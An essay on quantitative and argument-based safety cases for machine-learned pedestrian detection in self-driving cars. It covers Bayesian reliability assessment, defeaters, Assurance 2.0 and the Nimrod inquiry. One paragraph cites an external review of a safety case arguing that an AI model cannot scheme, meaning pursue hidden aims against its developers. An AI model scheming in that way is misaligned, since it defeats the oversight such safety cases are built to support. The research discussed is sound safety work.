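Aviation software has no physical theory of failure, and reactor vessels have a service record far too short to confirm their claimed failure rate. In each case, another kind of support makes up for the weakness, so a developer of street perception doesn't need every kind of support found in the precedents. But a new perception system enters service on city streets without complete requirements, a theory of its errors or a service record of its own. Careful development, tests and backup sensors are valuable, but regulators haven't accepted that combination for long enough to show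 how reliable it is.

A service record is the most realistic support for developers to acquire. Robotaxi fleets are already building one, but developers need to make a more limited claim for the first vehicles in service, supported by low speeds, a restricted route or a human who can still intervene. EASA similarly keeps learned components out of the most critical functions until it has more experience with them.

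## How an argument can support a probability

When a perception system has no service record, its developers have to support much of its claimed failure rate by argument, and the argument may be wrong. For example, the backup radar may fail in the same downpour as the camera, or simulated pedestrians may be easier to detect than real ones. Argument doubt is the probability that a safety case reaches a false conclusion for reasons like these. Reviewers can include it when they calculate how likely the system is to fail.

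### Argument doubt

Suppose a safety case claims that dangerous failures occur at a rate *p*. With probability *x* the argument is wrong, and the true rate is then *q*. The expected rate is

(1 − *x*)*p* + *xq*.

If the claimed failure rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour but there is a 1% chance that the true rate is 10⁻³, the expected rate is about 10⁻⁵ per hour, a hundred times the claimed one. The bad case contributes 99% of that expected rate. If the developers improved the detector and claimed 10⁻⁹, but the 1% chance of the bad case remained, the expected rate would still be about 10⁻⁵.

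| Claimed rate per hour | Doubt | Rate if the argument is wrong | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 1% | 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.01% | 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1% | 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

Reducing the doubt to 0.01% would mean that only one such argument in 10,000 is wrong, and nobody has a record of enough safety cases to check that. Developers can more easily limit the damage from a wrong argument, for instance by making the vehicle drive slowly or adding a simple emergency brake that works without the network.

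The expected rate averages over two cases, and no actual car fails at that rate. A fleet of 1,000 cars running day and night would have about one dangerous failure a year if the argument is right, and one an hour if it is wrong. An operator monitoring the fleet would notice the difference within a day and could stop the service, so the harm from a badly wrong argument also depends on how quickly the operator reacts.

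The same formula applies to measured rates. Suppose a fleet drives thirty million hours without a dangerous failure, which supports a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour by the 3/λ rule. If there is a 2% chance that one of the rule's assumptions is false (perhaps the test routes were too easy), and the true rate in that case is 10⁻⁵ per hour, the expected rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. A regulator who insists on a measured rate still relies on an argument, though usually a shorter one with fewer steps that could be wrong.

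Testing can also reduce argument doubt. In the first example, a car with a rate of 10⁻³ has a 0.7% chance of driving 5,000 hours without a dangerous failure. If the car completes those hours without one, the doubt falls from 1% to about 0.007% by Bayes' theorem, and the expected rate falls from 10⁻⁵ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁷.

This is a large gain from a short test, but it depends on knowing the rate in the bad case. If that rate were 2 × 10⁻⁴, the car would have a 37% chance of passing the same test, and the expected rate afterwards would be 8.4 × 10⁻⁷. After a successful test, a moderately bad system is a greater worry than a terrible one, because a terrible one would probably have failed.

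### Conservative Bayesian inference

In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with test results. The assessor can rarely justify a complete distribution. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) warns that people often choose one for mathematical convenience, which adds assumptions nobody has defended. When the data contain few or no failures, these assumptions can determine the result.

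Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that this system cannot fail dangerously". The method then gives the worst result across all priors consistent with this statement.

Suppose the system handles 10,000 demands without a failure. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act, such as a pedestrian stepping in front of the car. If the 90% claim is false, let the probability of failure per demand be *q*. The system then passes the test with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>10,000</sup>, and the expected failure probability afterwards is

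0.1 × *q*(1 − *q*)<sup>10,000</sup> / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − *q*)<sup>10,000</sup>].

The assessor doesn't know *q*, so the method looks for the value that makes this expression largest.

| *q* | Chance of passing the test | Expected failure probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.005% | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 37% | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 90% | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99% | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The maximum is about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per demand and occurs very close to *q* = 10⁻⁴, or one failure per 10,000 demands, the number in the test. Spreading the 10% doubt over several values of *q* can't produce a higher figure. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) prove for a broad class of such problems that the worst prior puts all its probability on a few isolated values.

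Neither the argument nor the test could support this figure alone. With the argument alone, the expected failure probability could be as high as 10%, because the system might fail on every demand if the claim is false. With the test alone, an assessor who initially considered all failure probabilities equally likely would expect a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴, twenty-five times the figure above.

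The strength of the prior claim has a large effect on the amount of testing:

| Prior confidence that the system cannot fail | Worst case after 10,000 demands | Failure-free demands needed for 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 million |
| 90% | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 390,000 |
| 99% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 37,000 |

Someone still has to justify the prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking how many similar past systems, with similar proof that they were free of dangerous faults, turned out to be free of them after long use. Engineers may be able to do this for a small, conventional shutdown system.

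### Claims that learned perception can support

Developers of a learned detector can't credibly claim that it never fails. They usually know its error rate, and even the pedestrian detector that was used only on a simulated country road missed some people. Zhao and colleagues note that engineers can't prove that the design of such components is correct. They suggest that prior confidence might instead come from simpler safety subsystems that stop the vehicle and may not use machine learning. This could work for a radar-triggered brake if the radar detects the danger.

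A single dangerous failure in the test also disproves the claim of perfection, and the assessor's original statement doesn't limit how often an imperfect system fails. In the worst case it fails almost every time, and as Salako and Muhammad explain, no number of later successes changes this conclusion. The conclusion is so pessimistic because the assessor never stated a belief about systems that are good but not perfect.

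For learned perception, the natural prior claim is that the failure probability is below some small value ε. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* gives an example: the 2018 paper imagines an assessor who is 90% confident that a robot's probability of catastrophic failure is below 0.001. The worst prior then puts 90% of the probability exactly at ε. If *n* demands pass without a failure, the expected failure probability is at most about

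ε + 0.039/*n*.

The second term is the result for the claim of perfection, so the weaker claim simply adds its own limit.

| Claim, held with 90% confidence | Worst case after 10,000 failure-free demands | After 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| The system cannot fail | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Its failure probability is below 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Its failure probability is below 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |

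If the assessor will state only this, no amount of failure-free testing brings the result below ε. To support 10⁻⁷, the developers need an argument that already reaches 10⁻⁷ with high confidence, and evidence about a network's errors on images falls far short of that. They can support a lower figure by stating more, such as how confident they are that the probability is below ε/10, but each statement needs its own evidence.

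The method is quite powerful for more modest targets. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a driverless car causes fewer than one death per ten billion miles, about a hundred times better than human drivers. If the fleet then drives 127 million miles without causing a death, the worst-case expected rate is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, about a twenty-sixth of the human rate. With only 50% prior confidence, it would still be about a fifth of the human rate. The 3/λ rule requires 275 million miles to show, at 95% confidence, merely that the car is no worse than human drivers. Much of the first result's strength comes from the prior, and the two results aren't directly comparable because an expected rate is a weaker claim than a 95% confidence bound.

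An assessor can easily misuse the method by applying the worst prior for one question to another. Suppose the assessor in the example, with 90% confidence in perfection and 10,000 successes, asks how confident they can be that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁶. The prior that was worst for the expected value places the remaining 10% at a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, which gives 96% confidence. The correct worst case is 90.1%, because the remaining 10% could instead lie just above 10⁻⁶, where the test would rarely reveal a failure. Zhao and colleagues warn that naive attempts to be conservative can produce overoptimistic results in this way.

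More cautious assumptions also require more testing. Salako and Muhammad compare an assessor who considers all failure probabilities equally plausible with one who specifies only how much probability lies in each of three ranges. Both want a 99% chance that the software will handle the next 46 demands. The first assessor needs 4,602 demands without a failure, and the second needs 46,861. If one failure occurs, they need totals of 9,229 and 52,320 demands, respectively.

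All these figures assume that failures are independent from one demand to the next, which may not hold during an evening of heavy rain. Salako and Muhammad report earlier results showing that small departures from this assumption can change the conclusions considerably.

### Combining tests, monitoring and scope

Doubt about an argument is easier to estimate if developers can divide it into specific causes. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues do this for the quantitative acceptance criterion in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*. Their example is a network that recognises stop signs in Germany and is allowed to miss a sign without a warning in at most 0.2% of images that contain one.

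With a perfect test set of 100,000 such images, the detector passes if it misses fewer than 149 signs. At a miss rate of 0.2% it would miss 200 on average, and the margin makes the conclusion reliable at a confidence level of 99.99%. The calculation then takes account of four other things:

- The car may leave the intended domain, for example by crossing into France or meeting a redesigned sign. Experts estimate that this happens in 0.05% of cases, and the calculation assumes that the detector then always fails.
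- A monitor may detect that the network's answer is doubtful. If it catches 85 of 200 misses in a test, the developers can claim at the same confidence level that it catches at least 30%.
- The car's GPS can show that it has left Germany. If this accounts for half of the cases outside the domain and the check works 99% of the time, it removes 49.5% of them.
- People mislabel some images. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, the calculation assumes that every wrong label hides a miss.

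Let *m* be the highest miss rate that the test leaves plausible, *o* the probability that the car is outside the domain, *d* the share of misses the monitor catches and *c* the share of out-of-domain cases that the GPS check catches. The probability of an unreported miss is then at most

*m*(1 − *o* − *d*) + *o*(1 − *c*).

Without the monitor and the GPS check, this is the formula for argument doubt, where *o* is the doubt and the bad case is certain failure. The table shows the largest *m* that keeps the result within 0.2%. Each row includes the factors in the rows above it.

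| Included in the calculation | Permitted miss rate, perfect labels | Permitted measured miss rate, 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Use outside the domain | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Monitor for doubtful answers | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| GPS check | 0.25% | 0.15% |

Developers can use this to see which measure helps most. In the example, removing the label errors would help more than the GPS check. The method also counts only what the monitor has been shown to catch. Kläs and colleagues give no credit for more advanced detectors of unfamiliar inputs, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the domain to test them on. They still recommend these detectors as a last line of defence.

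The figures are illustrative, and Kläs and colleagues left trials on real applications to future work. The target is also far higher than the failure rates in aviation. If a car passed ten stop signs an hour and had one image of each, a miss rate of 0.2% would mean an unreported miss every fifty hours on average.

The method would be hard to apply to a much stricter target because the terms add up. With 0.1% wrong labels and no monitor, even a detector that made no errors in the test couldn't support a miss rate below 0.1%. For a target of one miss in ten million, the developers would need almost perfect labels and an expert who could justify an estimate that the car leaves its domain in fewer than one in ten million cases. Relabelling the difficult images several times could correct many of the wrong labels. But experts have little to base the domain estimate on, because it includes situations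 that nobody has thought of.

### Weighting local errors by use

An ordinary test records whether a network classifies each image correctly. The method in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) also checks slightly altered versions of each image, since a network can classify an image correctly but fail when a few pixels change.

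The method divides all possible inputs into small cells and estimates two quantities for each cell *i*: the share λ<sub>*i*</sub> of inputs that the network gets wrong, and the probability *O*<sub>*i*</sub> that an input in service falls into that cell. These probabilities make up the operational profile, which describes how people will use the system. The overall probability of a wrong answer is

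λ = Σ *O*<sub>*i*</sub>λ<sub>*i*</sub>.

Errors in a common cell therefore count for more than errors in a rare one. The cells have to be small enough that all inputs in a cell have the same correct answer. For this, Dong and colleagues rely on earlier findings that the pixel values of images of different things normally differ by more than the small changes used in such tests.

They first tried the method on points in a square, where the network had to assign each point to one of two classes.

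| Data | Cells | Error on the test set | Estimated probability of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 62,500 | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 62,500 | 8.0% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.52% |

The difference between the last two columns is a reason for caution. If the data represent real use, as Dong and colleagues assume, both columns estimate the same probability, yet with sparse data the test error is almost ten times as high as the other estimate. They attribute the gap to the networks' robustness, meaning that the networks seldom change their answer when an input changes slightly.

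Another likely reason is how the method treats cells that contain no data. The correct answer there is unknown, so the method uses a majority vote of the network's own answers. If the network is consistently wrong throughout a cell, the method counts it as consistently right. Regions where a network performs very poorly matter most for a safety argument, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that trusting the majority vote is a strong assumption for networks that have such regions.

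Images have too many pixels for the method to examine every cell. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image to a few numbers, estimate the operational profile from those numbers, and test the inputs around each image in a random sample.

Dong and colleagues used this version to assess networks that recognise handwritten digits, small photographs, six objects in an underwater robot's simulated water tank, and five traffic signs in front of a real ground robot. The estimates stabilised as the sample grew. On the digits and photographs, ordinary networks did worse on the altered images than their test error suggested, and training on deliberately altered images made them more robust. For the ground robot, the same training reduced average precision from 0.98 to 0.81, and they warn that such a loss can make the system less reliable overall.

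In the case studies, the method ran on real equipment, but only on small tasks and with error rates far above any hardware target. The studies covered only classification. Dong and colleagues removed images with more than one labelled object from the underwater data for simplicity, and left claims about locating and tracking objects to future work. They also had no numerical target for the underwater robot, because nobody had collected suitable statistics on how often human divers or remote operators have accidents.

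In a city, the altered images would help with small disturbances such as camera noise, but much less with the man in the bear costume, who looks nothing like a slightly altered version of any pedestrian in the data.

### Estimates for each situation

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide the domain into situations that people can name, such as a clear day or a foggy dawn, and estimate performance separately in each. They intend the method for detectors that run in "shadow mode", where the software processes data from real traffic but doesn't control the car. Each success or failure updates the estimate for the situation in which it occurred. If the car calculates an 80% probability of rain, the observation counts 80% towards the rain estimate and 20% towards the dry-weather estimate.

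The method represents each estimate in subjective logic, a form of probability calculus that separates belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After *r* successes and *s* failures, the uncertainty is 2/(*r* + *s* + 2), so it is 1 before any observation and shrinks as data arrive. The expected success rate is (*r* + 2*a*)/(*r* + *s* + 2), where *a* is the rate the assessor assumes without data, usually 0.5.

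Herd and colleagues applied this to a current object detector, using the validation images from a large public dataset of American driving scenes. The table shows how many of the people in those images the detector found.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
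| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

The overall rate hides how badly the detector does in fog. With only 22 people in the fog sample, the true rate there has a 95% probability of being between about 10% and 44%, but even 44% is well below the overall 65%. The 22 people may also come from only a few images, in which case the range should be wider. A developer could respond by keeping the car off the road in fog or by collecting more foggy images. This is a clear practical benefit, although detection rates this low on single images are far below what a safety case would need.

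When Herd and colleagues combined the situations again, they got the same 65% as before, but with 21 times the uncertainty. The overall count assumes that every person is another observation of one fixed success rate, while the combined estimate reflects how little is known about fog. In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the method recovered the correct rates after 5,000 observations.

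The assumed rate *a* matters when data are scarce. The test images contained one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The method gives an expected success rate of 33%, and it would have given 50% with no truck. An optimistic assessor who set *a* to 0.9 would get 60% after the same miss. The high uncertainty shows that none of these figures is reliable, but this information is lost if someone copies only the expected rate into a larger calculation.

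Herd and colleagues acknowledge other limits. With dozens of conditions, most combinations would have almost no data. The method never discounts old observations, so the estimate may become too optimistic if the detector gets worse. It also assumes that the list of situations is complete. The method improves the estimate of *p* and shows where that estimate is weak, but the argument doubt *x* still has to account for any situations missing from the list.

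### Numbers for confidence in an argument

Researchers have proposed estimating *x* itself by assigning a number to the confidence in each piece of evidence and combining these numbers step by step into confidence in the top claim. Some methods use networks of conditional probabilities, while others use subjective logic or related theories that represent ignorance explicitly.

In 2017, the NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway published a review of a dozen such methods. Proponents had usually supported their method with one worked example whose result looked reasonable. Graydon and Holloway changed the examples and found that the methods could give implausible results. They concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether a critical system may enter service.

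Suppose a safety case covers ten hazards, with complete evidence that nine are controlled but none for the tenth, which is that the car may not detect pedestrians at night. Averaging the confidence over all ten hazards gives 90%, even though the car may kill pedestrians. Multiplying the confidence values avoids this mistake, but the result then depends on how finely the developers divided the argument. A case with 100 independent claims, each 99% certain, gets 37%, while the same case written as 50 broader claims, each also rated 99%, gets 61%.

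Supporters of quantification can answer that an implausible result is useful because it leads reviewers to look for the faulty step, and that the same mistakes may go unnoticed in informal judgement. This is a fair reason to use the numbers to find weak points, but it doesn't justify treating the final figure as a measured probability, since nobody has compared such figures with how often safety cases turned out to be wrong.

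To address this problem, John Rushby and the safety researcher Robin Bloomfield have reviewers check that the argument is logically sound, with only deductive steps above the evidence, before they assign probabilities. Reviewers would notice the missing evidence about pedestrians at night and stop the assessment at the first step, before any averaging could hide the gap.

For a sound argument, reviewers can then add up the doubts about the individual claims to get an upper limit on the doubt about the conclusion, even if the claims aren't independent. But the limit rises quickly with the number of claims. With twenty claims and a doubt of 1% about each, the total doubt could be as high as 20%. If the failure rate in the bad case is 10⁻³ per hour, the expected rate could be as high as 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. To keep the total doubt within 1%, the reviewers would have to be 99.95% sure of each of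 the twenty claims on average.

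## How to judge whether an argument is strong enough

Reviewers can add up only the doubts that someone has raised. In most safety cases, the people who raise them work for the company seeking approval, and they may overlook the most important doubt. A regulator has to consider this objection, among others, before accepting an argument in place of a demonstrated failure rate.

### Bias in favour of the system

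In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the safety researcher Nancy Leveson argued that engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, which psychologists call confirmation bias. For example, an engineer who has to show that a detector works in rain may collect rainy images on which it did well and never ask what kinds of rain are missing. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), Hobbs reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

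Defenders reply that engineers can make the search for faults part of the safety case by using defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence, such as "all the rainy images come from one afternoon". In the interviews for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 12 of 19 practitioners described using counter-arguments of this kind.

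The practice therefore seems fairly common, but outsiders can seldom check how hard the authors looked. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched the literature from 2004 to 2024 for published safety arguments with defeaters. It had only six, even after adding its researchers' own arguments for small drones.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer had prepared a safety case for the aircraft only a few years earlier.

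Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably escaped during refuelling and ignited on a very hot air duct. He believed that competent authors would have identified this danger and the aircraft would not have been lost.

He also found that the people involved had generally assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The manufacturer left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". An independent adviser was supposed to check the work, but neither the adviser nor the Ministry of Defence stopped it.

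A defender can say that this was a bad safety case and that, under the method's own rules, nobody should have signed it with so many open hazards. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and rename them "risk cases". A numerical target alone wouldn't have saved the aircraft either, because a calculated failure rate also leaves out any hazard the engineers overlooked. But a finished safety case can give people a reason to stop looking for hazards, so someone has to be able and willing to reject a bad one.

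### The point of refusal

A safety argument has no limit as clear as a numerical target, which lets a regulator refuse a system that fails three times in a test that allows no failures. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a certification authority accepts an assurance case if it has no major flaws in its reasoning or weaknesses in its evidence. Two assessors may disagree about whether a lack of night-time images is a major weakness, and a company that has spent billions on its cars has a strong incentive to say it isn't. Troubitsyna and colleagues say that one open problem in defining "safe enough" is how to resist political and business decisions that go against safety.

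A numerical target gives a clear limit only if someone can measure the rate. If developers instead calculate it from uncertain assumptions, they can adjust those assumptions until the result meets the target.

Regulators can also decide in advance when to reject an argument. For example, they could refuse approval if a defeater that might lead to a death is still open, or if the developers can't explain a dangerous failure in a test. Troubitsyna and colleagues suggest asking whether the uncertainty about a car's safety is so large that the risk of an unacceptable outcome is too high. If it is, the developers may have to collect more data before deployment. Such rules make refusal easier to justify, although reviewers still have to judge when a defeater is closed.

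### Thin evidence that safety cases help

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins say there is only weak empirical evidence that safety cases are valuable. The main study of their effectiveness relied on existing literature and practitioners' accounts of their own work, and reports from big projects are little more than detailed anecdotes. Engineers might improve safety more if they spent the time they spend on a safety case following a detailed, prescriptive standard instead. This criticism carries some weight because all three researchers work at the University of York, where much of the method originated.

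They also point out that hardly any safety activity has better evidence. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, likewise write that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, even though aviation software has a good safety record. Accidents are rare, projects differ, and no company will develop the same aircraft twice to compare two methods.

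Habli and colleagues outline a study that would compare three approaches: a structured safety case, a detailed list of hazards, and the documents that aviation's software standard requires. Researchers would count software-related safety incidents over five years of operation. One plausible but unconfirmed hypothesis is that a more rigorous argument makes little difference for the wheel brakes of a conventional airliner but reduces incidents for software that taxis an unmanned aircraft. Such a result would favour safety cases for learned perception.

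The lack of evidence is therefore a poor reason to choose another untested method over a safety case, but a better reason to choose a measured failure rate wherever engineers can get one, because that rate is direct evidence about the system.

### How well reviewers find flaws

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two team members review three real safety cases. Each reviewer separately marked the reasoning they considered faulty, and the two then agreed on a joint list.

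| Safety case | Length of the reviewed part | Flaws found by A | Flaws found by B | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller vertical distances between aircraft in European airspace | 9 pages | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste store in Swiss clay | 22 pages | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Joint air traffic system for Europe | 2 pages | 10 | 8 | 14 |

In the first case, only four of the 29 flaws were found by both reviewers, and all four were uses of irrelevant evidence. Most flaws of this type came from one recurring inference, which reviewer A stopped marking after the first few times. The reviewers found 13 flaws of other types, but none of these was found by both. One use of irrelevant evidence was in an argument that the design of a pilot training programme was valid. Three of the four reasons given were only that someone had specified parts of the programme.

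The reviews of SMIRK, the pedestrian braking system, used the overlap between reviewers' findings to estimate how many problems they had missed. The overlap was too small for a useful estimate, but many flaws probably remain. For the joint air traffic system, the same method suggests about 20 flaws, of which the reviewers found 14.

This was a case study with only two reviewers, who weren't experts in the fields concerned, and two of the three safety cases were preliminary. Nobody knew the true number of flaws. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials to test whether a list of common fallacies helps students and engineers recognise faulty safety arguments.

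*Inspection Guidelines to Identify Security Design Flaws* (2019), from a neighbouring field, reports an experiment in which the total number of flaws was known. Six participants used written guidelines to search software designs for 48 security flaws. On average, they found 23.7 in about two and a half hours and raised few false alarms.

If each reviewer of a safety argument independently found half of its flaws, two reviewers would together find three quarters and five would find 97%. But some flaws are much harder to notice than others. If each reviewer has only a 5% chance of noticing a particular flaw, five reviewers together have a 23% chance.

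Outside reviewers can still find many problems in a safety argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that an AI model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developers. Two reviewers each examined one branch of the argument and then criticised the other's work. The team found an incomplete main claim, poorly defined terms, missing justifications and unresolved defeaters. Developers of a pedestrian detector could easily make the same mistakes, although this case did not concern perception.

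AI can also suggest doubts, called defeaters, for people to check. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 AI-generated defeaters for two industrial safety cases, one for a car's cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. Human reviewers scored how specific and reasonable the parts of each defeater were. A longer list of good defeaters is useful, but it doesn't show how many important ones are missing.

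### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method in which authors have to record the doubts about a safety case as well as its support. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) used it to write argument templates for autonomous systems. The method allows only five kinds of step:

- Concretion makes a vague claim precise. "The detector is reliable" might become "the detector misses at most 1% of pedestrians within 40 metres".
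- Substitution replaces a claim with an equivalent one, for example about the detector in the laboratory instead of the one in the car.
- Decomposition divides a claim into parts, such as performance by day and by night.
- Calculation derives one value from others, such as the overall miss rate from the rates for day and night.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim directly to evidence, such as a test report.

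Authors justify each step with a side claim. For the substitution above, the side claim might be that both detectors use the same software and the same type of camera. Requiring a side claim would have exposed the weakness in the argument about pilot training, because its authors would have had to claim that specifying a programme makes it valid.

A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, for example "the detector missed 3% of pedestrians in the latest test". An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for the claim, for example "everyone in the test was standing upright". The authors must answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They can also write a counter-case, an attempt to prove the opposite of the main claim, which is close to what Leveson wanted. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for recording which claim a defeater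 affects, how serious it is, when it might arise, how the operator monitors it and what risk remains.

Assurance 2.0 aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the conclusion. This standard is demanding because reviewers have to consider both whether the present evidence supports the claim and whether anything they might still learn could overturn it.

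Much still depends on what assessors consider credible. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in CLARISSA* (2024) stresses that people have to judge the evidence, the assumptions and the justification for each step. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating confidence from defeaters as a research topic. In many situations, they expect assessors simply to judge whether the remaining doubts are significant.

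In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon doubts that formal logic improves safety arguments, partly because fewer people can follow a formal argument. This matters for machine perception on streets, because the person who knows that carnival floats use a certain street in February may be a local bus driver with no training in logic.

### Defeaters for a claim about test data

Suppose a developer claims that "the test data represent the streets where the car will drive". The developer first makes this precise by naming a city and a year, and by stating that each kind of situation makes up about the same share of the test data as of driving in service. The developer then divides the claim into smaller claims about places, times, weather, people and objects, and the camera. The side claim is that nothing else affects the detector's errors.

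| Defeater | What the developer can do | Status for a whole city |
|---|---|---|
| The data omit some districts or hours | Compare the recordings with the planned trips and fill the gaps | Closed |
| The data contain little snow or heavy rain | Record more, or park the cars in such weather | Closed |
| Thousands of images show the same few people | Count separate encounters instead of images | Closed |
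| The cars have a newer camera than the test vehicles | Record again with the new camera | Closed |
| Test drivers behaved differently from the software | Assign routes at random and compare again once the software drives | Partly open before launch |
| The people labelling the images overlooked some objects | Have others label them again and compare with lidar | Partly open |
| The streets have changed since the recordings | Keep recording and discard old data | Open again after each change |
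| Rare situations are missing | Collect more data, which helps only down to a certain frequency | Open |
| Something that nobody has thought of affects the errors | Test the network on unusual images and count surprises | Open |

Developers can close the first four with careful work, which may well prevent more accidents than debating costumes would. More data of the same kind can't close the last two. A situation that occurs in one in a million encounters has a 90% chance of being absent from 100,000 recorded encounters, and a city may have many such situations.

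The last defeater challenges the side claim that the test data cover everything relevant. Next week a car might fail to detect a man in a bear costume, and the developers might discover that shaggy outlines cause the network to miss people. That would be credible new information that overturns the claim. For a whole city, the claim therefore doesn't meet the standard of Assurance 2.0.

The developers could make a more modest claim, as is possible for motorway scenarios, that the data include every kind of situation above a certain frequency. But the safety case would then need another reason to believe that the car can handle rarer situations. Assurance 2.0 makes it easy to see when that reason is missing, but the developers still have to supply it.

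On a fixed shuttle route, developers can do much better because they can record the same streets every day for a year, ask residents about regular events, and have someone inspect the route each morning. The inspection would catch most changes within a day. Unusual people and objects can still appear at any time, so the last two defeaters remain, although they probably affect fewer situations.

### The application to self-driving vehicles

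*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a system from the British company Wayve, in which a single neural network performs all driving tasks. Most of the researchers work at the University of Warwick, and one works at Wayve.

The argument starts with the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe and divides it into three phases: requirements, testing and service. These phases contain 15 activities, such as planning tests or handling incidents. For each activity, the developers have to justify the people, tools, methods, materials and organisation involved, and show how they checked each one. This gives ten parts per activity and at least 150 in total.

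This scheme makes it hard to forget a stage of development, but most of the published examples concern documents and qualifications. For example, the developers show that suitable people planned the tests by providing the planners' CVs and a report confirming that they meet the criteria for the job. The evidence on training and test data includes a validation report and a score from a separate framework for assessing datasets.

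Such a report might well reveal that some districts or types of weather are missing. But the published tables contain no worked defeaters, so readers can't see how the developers would deal with situations nobody has thought of. Chen and colleagues say their framework ensures exhaustive coverage of safety arguments. It may cover every stage of development, but that doesn't mean it covers everything a car might meet. They acknowledge that their qualitative measures are insufficient for complex evidence and leave additional numerical measures to future work.

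### Conditions that limit the damage from a wrong argument

An argument with open defeaters may still be good enough if a mistake in it would do little harm and someone would notice it quickly. Researchers have proposed several conditions that help limit the harm and reveal mistakes early.

Troubitsyna and colleagues recommend using learned components first where failures do little harm, and treating these applications as a chance to learn. EASA's exclusion of learned components from the most critical aircraft functions has a similar effect. Engineers can then gather evidence about their methods without risking many lives, which helps answer the objection that such evidence is thin. Starting there also limits the harm if a safety argument turns out to be flawed. But minor failures add up, and 1,000 slow vehicles that each knock someone over once a year cause almost three accidents a day.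 A slow vehicle can also kill a child who has fallen in front of it.

The seminar participants also favoured an independent barrier, in which conventional components guard the learned one. The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues include separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. This is the best answer to overlooked hazards, because a brake that reacts to any solid object works even if nobody anticipated that object. But a simple guard can't tell a plastic bag from a child, so the vehicle loses much of the benefit of a learned detector. The participants warned developers not to claim that two systems are diverse without proof that they differ enough. Developers also need a rule for what happens when the guard and the learned detector disagree.

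Another proposal is to let the number of vehicles grow only as operating evidence accumulates. Troubitsyna and colleagues describe a version that companies already use: a company first drives with safety drivers, then uses that record to justify driving without them, and then extends the service. The participants disagreed about whether testing on the public this way is responsible. They also noted that a single crash upsets the statistics, so the company may argue that the crash was extremely rare, was someone else's fault, or had a cause that is already fixed in the next version.

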